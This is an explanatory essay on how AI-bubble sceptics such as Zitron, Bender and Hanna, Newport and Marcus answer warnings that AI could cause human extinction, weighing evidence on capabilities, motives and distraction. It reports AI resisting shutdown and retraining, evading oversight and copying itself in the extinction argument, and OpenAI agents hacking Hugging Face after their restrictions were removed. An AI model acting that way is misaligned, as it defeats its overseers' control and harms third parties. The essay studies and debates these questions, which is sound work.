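# How AI bubble sceptics answer warnings of human extinction from AI

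## Who the sceptics are and why they doubt that AI could end humanity

AI bubble sceptics are critics who think that companies, investors and journalists greatly overstate what generative AI can do, what it earns or what it is worth. Generative AI, the software behind ChatGPT and its rivals, produces text, images or code on request. The sceptics found a large audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and investors began putting large sums into the industry. Over the same period, a growing number of AI researchers, some of them employed by AI companies, warned that more advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity, a danger usually called existential risk, or x-risk. Most of the sceptics reject this warning, but they dispute different parts of it.

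Ed Zitron writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. In *I Will Never Respect A Website*, he says his paid edition runs to between 5,000 and 18,000 words a week, much of it on the finances of OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book attacking what they call AI hype. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the author of *Deep Work*, disputes the companies' technical claims more than their share prices. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks trained on data alone are a poor route to general intelligence, but he takes the dangers of AI seriously.

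### The argument they are answering

Two terms come up constantly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The argument for extinction then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies build systems more capable than people, perhaps by having AI design its own successors (recursive self-improvement).
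2. Training gives such a system goals that nobody intended. Developers do not write a modern AI's aims line by line. They adjust the system until its behaviour scores well, and quite different goals could produce the same good scores.
3. The system resists correction, because a shutdown or retraining would keep it from reaching its goals.
4. People lose control, and the system pursues its goals at their expense.

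Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the last two steps, in which a rogue AI might evade oversight, copy itself, attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. It also lists a scenario in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon. The argument concerns future systems, and Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

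People who take the argument seriously often give a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The estimates Axios collected range from 99.99 per cent (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy) through 10 to 25 per cent (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that the risk is much lower than that of nuclear war. Bender and Hanna open their book with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their figure, and they call such estimates fantasy with no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, similarly told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". He still thinks the danger is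 worth worrying about, and the lack of data doesn't justify an estimate of zero either.

Zitron, Bender and Hanna, and Newport all reject the first step of the argument. They deny that the companies are building systems more capable than people, or know how to. Marcus denies only that language models will get there by themselves. Bender and Hanna also object to talk of AI having unintended goals. They reject the whole project of "alignment", or giving AI the goals people want, because they think it takes the arrival of AI for granted. Newport's essay does not address the later steps. So most of the dispute is about capability, and much of it is about what AI will be able to do in the future.

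### Why they think the companies cannot get there

Bender and Hanna start by arguing that "AI" "is a marketing term", which sellers apply to unrelated products so that each seems more impressive by association. They prefer to speak of automation and ask what someone is automating. They list five kinds: making decisions (who gets bail or a loan), classifying (matching a face to a photograph), recommending (the order of a social media feed), converting one format to another (speech to text, French to English), and generating text and images. They approve of some of these tools, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists pick out the parts of a scan to examine closely. But they deny that all the tools share a single "intelligence" that is growing.

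Text generators do most to create that impression, and Bender draws on linguistics to show why. A word has a form (its spelling or sound) and a meaning (what somebody uses it to talk about). Fluent speakers meet the two together and find it hard to separate them. As Bender explains in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a language model handles only form. It models which bits of words go together in its training text and repeatedly produces a likely next piece. Readers then imagine a mind behind the text. Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such a system, which strings words together by probability with nothing to communicate.

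In the chapter on doom in *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say that general intelligence has no clear definition and that there is no solid evidence that current research is on a path towards it. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog quotes this in his review, *"The AI Con" Con*, and answers that people argue about how to define knowledge without concluding that nobody knows anything. He adds that the book looks only at the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text and skips reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. AI systems now find new mathematical proofs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they just shuffle word-forms. He also objects that a machine need not be conscious to steer towards an outcome. The review is hostile throughout, but it seems right on these points. The extinction argument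 is just as strong when restated in Bender and Hanna's own vocabulary, as a worry about automation that carries out long plans better than people can.

The sceptics do have a reply to warnings about future AI. Bender told KQED that the industry relies on "citations to the future". Nobody would excuse a car's poor mileage because a later model will do better, she argued, yet AI companies ask to be excused for that reason. This is excellent advice for someone choosing software, but it applies less well to warnings, because any warning about a technology has to concern what it may do later.

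Zitron's case is more commercial. In a January 2025 interview, On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, he starts from the same fact about probability. He argues that a language model only guesses the next word, so it has no knowledge and will always produce some falsehoods with complete assurance (hallucinations). Banks and hospitals tolerate very few mistakes, so the large corporate market that a software boom needs will not appear. By his figures, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. He thought the companies could not solve these problems with more training, because they would need four times the text on the entire internet. In *Revenge of The Business Idiot* he calls the language model a "mindless, unprofitable, unreliable tool" that has consumed more than a trillion dollars. He spends little time on extinction, but if the technology had already peaked in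 early 2024, as he held, there was nothing to fear from it.

The argument depends entirely on that "if". The forum user simianwords has collected some of Zitron's forecasts, including this one from 2024: "I see no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more". (The transformer is the design underlying nearly all language models.) Yet in the On the Media interview, Zitron named one way round the shortage of text. He said the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model partly on synthetic data, which is generated by software, and that this made the model very good at coding and mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong.

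Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within years. He does not call current AI useless, but he says of superintelligent machines that "We have no idea how to create such machines". He argues that they may be impossible, and that if they are possible, they still require many key inventions. He says making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement, the hope that AI will find the missing inventions itself, a trope that futurists have been selling since the 1960s and a way of avoiding technical detail.

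Two months later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company had given it unusual access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. These findings count against the view that self-improvement is only a story, but they fall well short of refuting Newport. Research at double speed may still run into a problem that needs a new idea, and outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

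Newport is also the clearest example of a sceptic who dismisses superintelligence but is still alarmed about AI. He points to OpenAI's experiments in the summer of 2026, which led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI took an ordinary language-model agent (a model that acts through software tools), added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment, all to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hoping one avoids crashing for long enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants outside intervention to stop it.

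### Overvalued, weak, harmless

Three claims often appear together in this debate, but each needs its own evidence: that AI companies are overvalued, that current AI is weak, and that future AI cannot be dangerous.

The dot-com crash is the standard illustration. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value. Amazon's shares lost more than nine tenths, and Pets.com closed within a year of going public. Someone who called such shares absurdly overpriced in 1999 was right, but would have been wrong to infer that online shopping was a fad. Nor could anyone tell from the collapse in prices whether the internet would later carry ransomware into hospitals.

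Zitron rejects the comparison with the dot-com bubble. He told On the Media that companies in those years discovered e-commerce "and then ran it in the worst way possible", whereas generative AI contains no such discovery. This reply concedes that an industry can be overvalued without its technology being worthless, so he has to show separately that generative AI is weak. His remarks on DeepSeek undercut that claim. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value during one week in January 2025, and Zitron's explanation was that DeepSeek's model worked really well and had cost $5.5 million to train, against $100 million or more for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On this account, the American companies look overvalued because good AI has become cheap to make. Cheap, capable AI in many hands would be bad for shareholders, but if the extinction argument has any merit, it would not make anyone safer.

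The argument that AI is harmless because it is weak also needs a reason to think that AI will stay weak. The programmer and essayist Dan Luu set out to check how well such reasons have held up.

### How weak is current AI?

For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT in 2026 for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it pointed to. He excluded near-tautologies, unfalsifiable predictions and predictions that ChatGPT had misread. One Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse. Luu points out that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, and Luu leaves the prediction unscored.

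Luu judges nearly all of the rest wrong, in both reasoning and result. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. He wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired, and Gemini reached 750 million. He also argued in 2024 that hallucinations would never become rarer. Luu answers that programmers could already work around them by running a model in a loop until its code passed the tests.

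The scores are Luu's own judgements of a list of predictions that a chatbot drew up. Luu says his post almost certainly contains errors, and he corrected one prediction after a reader showed that it probably concerned GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. He scored only predictions whose date had passed, so a bust in 2027 could still prove Zitron right about the money. Zitron's only recorded answer has little substance. When *Vanity Fair* asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he replied that he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*. The same article notes that Luu's list of misses runs to November 2025. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that Zitron's conclusion has stayed the same while his arguments for it have changed.

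Direct measurements give a mixed picture. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the leading models on METR's original chart doubled every four months, which would multiply it eightfold in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

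These numbers are rough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model's headline horizon of 12 hours had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would take to do them. The November update added longer tasks. Luu thinks METR's measure is not meaningful at all, so his low opinion of Zitron's record does not depend on it. Zitron's complaint about reliability also still applies to any job where nobody can easily check the result, since a model fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. But on any reading, these figures are inconsistent with the technology having peaked in early 2024.

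The models do badly at tasks that require judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for disputing exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed this new testing and said the poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

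The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tests, in which models must complete regular staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, to the standard Epoch sets for people. In October the two leading models averaged 65 per cent of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify which findings mattered.

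A sceptic can fairly cite Epoch's result against anyone who says that AI already does the work of a research staff. The result helps Newport more than Zitron, because Newport's argument requires only that AI lack some ability that more of the same training will not supply, and AI could lack that ability and still be useful. Choosing a research direction and recognising an important result are good candidates. An AI would also need these abilities to design a better AI without people, so the first step of the extinction argument depends heavily on whether the models stay bad at them.

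## The claim that warnings of doom advertise AI or distract from its harms

Anyone who thinks that AI companies cannot build superintelligence has to explain why so many people who have worked for them say they are afraid of it. Many sceptics answer that the fear attracts investors, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. Bender, Hanna and others add that it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Either claim could be true without the other, since a warning might raise no money and still take up the Senate's time.

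### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which Vice identifies as *You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was writing about critics outside the industry. Some of them accepted the promises of entrepreneurs and their press offices that self-driving cars, genetic engineering or cryptocurrency would transform society, and objected only that the transformation would be bad. He also blamed academics who, since the 1990s, had won grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another and had repeated the industry's most dramatic predictions. For example, if Meta tells investors that it can make people buy almost anything,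 a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

Later writers applied the term "criti-hype" to the companies' own staff. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vinsel accused critics of credulously taking their ideas about a technology from its promoters, whereas Jones accuses people who build the technology of salesmanship. Both accusations are sound only if the predicted change isn't coming. If it is coming, a person who repeats the prediction and worries about it is right. Deciding whether a warning is criti-hype therefore requires first judging what AI will be able to do.

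### How a warning could sell AI

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He reasons that someone who believes AI can wipe out civilisation will readily believe it can answer email. Belief in the technology's power then becomes belief in its value, which brings in money.

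In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explains why people would go on building something that they think might kill everyone. He writes that "The risk is the justification", since developers can argue that if conscientious people do not build it, worse people will. He points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

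The weakest step in the argument is the one from AI's power to its value as an investment. A machine that its makers cannot control is a poor investment, and an investor who took a 10 per cent chance of extinction literally would also expect governments to intervene. The warning works as a sales pitch only for investors who believe AI will be powerful but discount the risk of extinction, though perhaps many do. Seymour's step has better historical support, but it requires the founders and their recruits to believe the warning, so it fits poorly with the idea that they are pretending.

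Zitron comes closest to saying that the warnings are meant as marketing. On the podcast *The Last Invention* he mocked Geoffrey Hinton for saying "I'm scared of a computer". According to Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, he also argued that Hinton's warnings are marketing for AI companies, because a scary product seems powerful and that raises a company's valuation. That programme is hostile to Zitron and paraphrases the remark instead of quoting it, so he may have meant only that the warnings help the companies. If he meant that Hinton intends to promote them, the claim is hard to believe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Hinton left Google in 2023 specifically so that he could speak freely about the risk. The podcast's host also reminded Zitron of private emails from 2017 in which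 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, discussed their own fears about AGI. Zitron dismissed the three as "bloviating rich guys", but even if they were, their private emails were probably not marketing.

Serazio avoids the problem by saying that the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not". This version of the advertising claim concerns only the effect of the warnings, so proof that they are sincere cannot refute it. But its defenders have to show that the warnings do help to sell AI.

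### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, counted 159 million views for Coxon's post and 41 million for Hubinger's. The Overspill (2026) quotes a BBC report that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", a qualification missing from much of the argument that followed.

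Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. The sceptics took the second view, or something close to it:

- Mark (2026), in *AI doom warning is vague and non-specific, don’t fall for it*, quotes Zitron's reply, which added that none of the companies was slowing down.
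- Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress potential investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do. Paris Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*.
- Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called such announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Kat Tenbarge, a journalist, wrote the article partly because anxious readers had told her that they could not see what an industry gains by predicting extinction.

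Zitron's complaint about vagueness is fair to Coxon's post, which gave little idea of how AI would kill anyone. His remark that nobody was slowing down supports his case less well. Coxon was making the same complaint, and a company might carry on because it is reckless rather than because its warnings are insincere.

Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his shares vested. Employees must stay six months to receive them, and he had stayed four. (Tenbarge puts his stay at about six weeks, or a few months at most, and links to a post by Zitron.) He still owns a stake in OpenAI, so he could profit if talk of extinction lifts the value of the whole industry, although publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be an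 odd way to seek that profit.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suspects a different kind of publicity. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt. But he says that Coxon belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI, the effective altruism movement, before he joined either company, and that the network helped to stage his exit. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the movement has put a lot of money into AI safety. Even if Goertzel is right, he is describing a political campaign against the companies rather than an advertisement for them.

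Hubinger is the harder case because he still works at Anthropic. In Jacobin, Seymour calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned, even approved", though he accepts that Hubinger and Coxon believe what they say. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, says no public relations team would have signed off on the post. Neither gives evidence of what Anthropic's managers knew beforehand. Hubinger's own history is more informative. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points to a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI would kill us if it thought it could. At the time, Claude did not exist and Anthropic had no share sale to promote.

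### Does money follow the warnings?

Still, the sceptics are right that years of warnings have not frightened investors away. Serazio recalls that the signatories of an open letter in March 2023 asked for a pause in training more powerful systems. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since then, and by September 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers what it calls a simpler explanation for why warnings and money could rise together: ChatGPT made people want to invest in generative AI, and the resulting rush made other people worry about where it was heading. A technology getting more powerful would attract both investment and alarm, even if no investor ever read a warning. The share sale is also weak evidence, because warnings are frequent enough that some will fall close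 to a big financial event. Lichtenberg lists several safety-motivated departures and statements since 2023. Most of them also had a small audience. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, with much the same message as Coxon's.

Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach largely to a public that had already turned against the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Warnings of doom would probably be poor advertising to that audience. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited the companies' own admissions that the technology was escaping their control when he proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. Tenbarge may be right that companies hope to shape regulation by sounding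 worried, but they can't have hoped for these measures.

The industry's paid advertising focuses on subjects other than doom. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes some that show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. But a message that repels consumers might attract investors. This evidence therefore counts less against the claim that warnings of doom advertise AI to investors than against the broader claim that they advertise AI in general.

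Companies have also held products back. Anthropic gave one new model to only a few selected partners because of how powerful it was, which meant turning away customers. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, called this approach "fear-based marketing" and added that the doomerism hadn't helped. Sceptics can cite him because he sells the same kind of product and thinks that fear is a sales technique. But he was responding to the restricted release and to a warning from Dario Amodei about unemployment, not to a prediction of extinction. He was also criticising a competitor, and his second remark suggests that he thought the technique was bad for business. A restricted release can be both a sincere precaution and excellent publicity, so we can infer little from it about which the company intended.

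None of this measures whether warnings raise AI companies' valuations. A researcher could test that by comparing funding and share prices just after prominent warnings with those at other times, allowing for product launches and financial results. Anthropic would make a poor subject because it had no public share price in September 2026. Until there are good figures of this kind, the claim that warnings raise valuations is a plausible guess about investors' psychology.

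If the guess is correct and every warning from an AI company is worth a billion dollars to it, listeners should give those warnings less weight. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is no evidence either way, and somebody who previously put the risk at 3 per cent should leave it there rather than lower it to zero. A locksmith profits from fear of burglars, and the sensible response is to look up the burglary figures. For AI, this means looking at the evidence on capabilities and listening to people with less to gain, such as Hinton. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. Researchers have interests too, but few of them stood to profit from selling Anthropic shares.

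Arguments from motive are also easy to use against the sceptics. Zitron sells a newsletter that attacks AI, and Things I Know Nothing About says that his public relations firm has AI companies among its clients. These facts don't show whether he is right about AI's faults, such as how often chatbots make things up.

In Jacobin, Seymour gives a separate reason to think the warnings false. He says that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who warn about AI start by calling regular behaviour a "goal" and then treat that goal as a real cause. This is the right sort of argument, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has something to sell. But it faces the objection that Bentham's Bulldog raised against *The AI Con*, that a machine can steer towards an outcome without an inner life. For example, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did so whether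 or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

### Does doom crowd out present harms?

In a 2023 article for *Scientific American* and again in *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna claimed that warnings of extinction distract from AI's existing harms. Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, summarises the book's distinction between "boosters", who promote AI, and "doomers", who in Bender and Hanna's view merely add to the hype by exaggerating AI's importance while ignoring its present threats to people and the planet. The book argues that anyone truly concerned about humanity's future would be working to decarbonise the economy, but developers are instead training ever larger models that use ever more energy.

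Bender and Hanna (2026) apply this criticism to Bernie Sanders, a politician they otherwise respect, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May episode of their podcast. Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, with the physicist Max Tegmark among the speakers. Hanna complains that Sanders mentions data centres and labour only in asides and then "focuses primarily on the doomerism". Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, says everyone understands that people decide whether to build and use nuclear weapons, whereas talk of a rogue superintelligence shifts responsibility from its makers to an imaginary machine. Bender concedes that one panellist, David Krueger, did seem to hold the companies partly accountable. So did Sanders, who compared them to people building a runaway train with no brakes.

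Their evidence that lawmakers are being distracted is thin. When Sanders says that the Senate has held no serious discussion of the existential threat, Bender answers that one of Schumer's nine AI forums dealt with nothing else. That refutes Sanders, but it also means that the other eight forums were not devoted to it. Maréchal herself praises a press conference on AI and jobs that Sanders had held with union leaders a few weeks earlier. Her argument about money is more promising. She says that effective altruists are paying for fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns in Washington. Such funding could change what policy staff work on without changing any voter's mind.

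Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how great their impact would be.

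The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim holds for ordinary readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
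|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one of those is distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A defender of the distraction claim could use only this result, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely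 than existential ones throughout.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent sign of distraction after a single exposure to headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect. People can also rate every risk as very worrying, while a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

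How much institutions have to choose between preventing extinction and addressing present harms probably depends on the harm. In computer security they hardly have to choose, because work to contain today's models would be useful to people on both sides. Coxon said that the Hugging Face breach helped persuade him to speak out, and Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start, whatever one thinks about alignment. But a senator drafting a treaty on superintelligence does nothing for someone whose classmates have used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. A study of how lawmakers spend their time would be most likely to find distraction from harms of that kind.

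## Gary Marcus's position between the camps

Gary Marcus thinks investors and journalists greatly overrate language models, but he also wants the US government to take some products built on them off the market because he considers them dangerous to the public. Many sceptics treat AI's weakness as a reason to ignore warnings about it, while people who fear extinction usually point to how fast AI is improving. Marcus mainly fears AI that works badly and controls too much.

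### Why weak AI can be dangerous

Marcus has criticised neural networks in public since 1992. He told the interviewer Leah Hoffmann that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators, which fit a curve to the examples in their training data. Such a system can do well on cases close to its examples and fail without warning on others. Marcus prefers neurosymbolic AI, which adds explicit rules and logic. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he complains that "going all-in" on language models deprives any better approach of money. But he wrote in December 2024, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that "AGI will come, just not soon".

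None of this makes today's systems safe, because the harm a system can do depends on what it controls as well as how clever it is. In a video for the website Big Think, from around the time of his 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus compared AI systems to people in the White House, whose power matters more than how bright they are.

Marcus gave an example in a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP, which the Taipei Times carried. Someone uses AI to manipulate the financial markets and causes "all kinds of mayhem". Americans blame Russia, which had nothing to do with it. The two countries retaliate against each other, and the conflict perhaps ends in nuclear war.

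The AI in this story only has to help deceive people cheaply, and a chatbot that makes things up can do that. It doesn't matter whether a language model understands anything, because it needs no goals of its own and people make every later decision. The story is weakest after the deception begins. Governments forged documents long before AI, and a state deciding whether to attack a nuclear power has intelligence services to check who was responsible. Cheaper forgeries would make false alarms more common, but Marcus would also have to show that governments will believe more of them.

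Other dangers on his list come from AI that its owners trust with a job it cannot do reliably, such as choosing targets for a weapon. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, explains how an agent comes to act on a bad guess. An ordinary program describes a goal and the current situation to a language model and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out the answer, updates its description and repeats the process, a loop that does not require superintelligence. Newport considers most such agents harmless, including those that millions of programmers use. He worries about the kind that hacked Hugging Face and may run for days without supervision.

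Marcus says current machines are a problem because they are too unreliable, not because they are "too smart". The hacking of Hugging Face only partly fits this description. A language model from 2020 was also unreliable, but it could not have broken into a company, whatever tools it had. Unreliable systems can become more dangerous as they become more capable, so Marcus has good reason to worry about rapid progress too.

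### What he has said about extinction

In the Big Think video, Marcus called takeover stories science fiction. He discussed Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paper clips and eventually turns people into them. Marcus argued that a machine clever enough to hunt people down for their metal would have a lot of common sense, and that this and a basic law against harming humans would rule out such an outcome. He added that computers had learned to beat the best humans at Go, a board game about taking territory, without acquiring any desire for actual territory. The first argument too readily assumes that a machine that understands a rule will obey it. A machine may know what people mean by harm and still pursue something else, if its training has given it a goal that nobody intended. The point about Go is sound but limited, because a program that can only play Go has no way to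 seek anything else.

By 2023 Marcus was more worried, though still not about extinction. In March he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May he testified to the Senate beside Sam Altman and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI. But he did not sign the one-sentence statement, released soon afterwards, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "I’m not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he told AFP, because the scenarios were "not that concrete". He also asked why anyone who believed in the risk was working on the technology.

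In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira (2025), in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, described the question as whether p(doom) is about 50 per cent or less than 1 per cent. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalled arguing that people are too genetically diverse, too widely spread and too resourceful for AI to kill them all, so catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely".

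In that July post Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%" because of Elon Musk. Musk had said, while presenting Grok 4, the latest chatbot from his company xAI, that he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly. Grok was also producing antisemitic messages that xAI could not stop. Marcus concluded that one man now had worldwide influence, leverage over governments, a taste for risk and an AI he could not control, and hoped to add billions of robots. Musk himself has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios.

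The change fits Marcus's general view, since he was alarmed by who had the power and still called Grok "a long way from AGI". But it is hard to tell what the 3 per cent measures, because the post begins with the literal extinction of humanity and ends with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is a much less severe outcome.

### His response to Coxon and the call for a boycott

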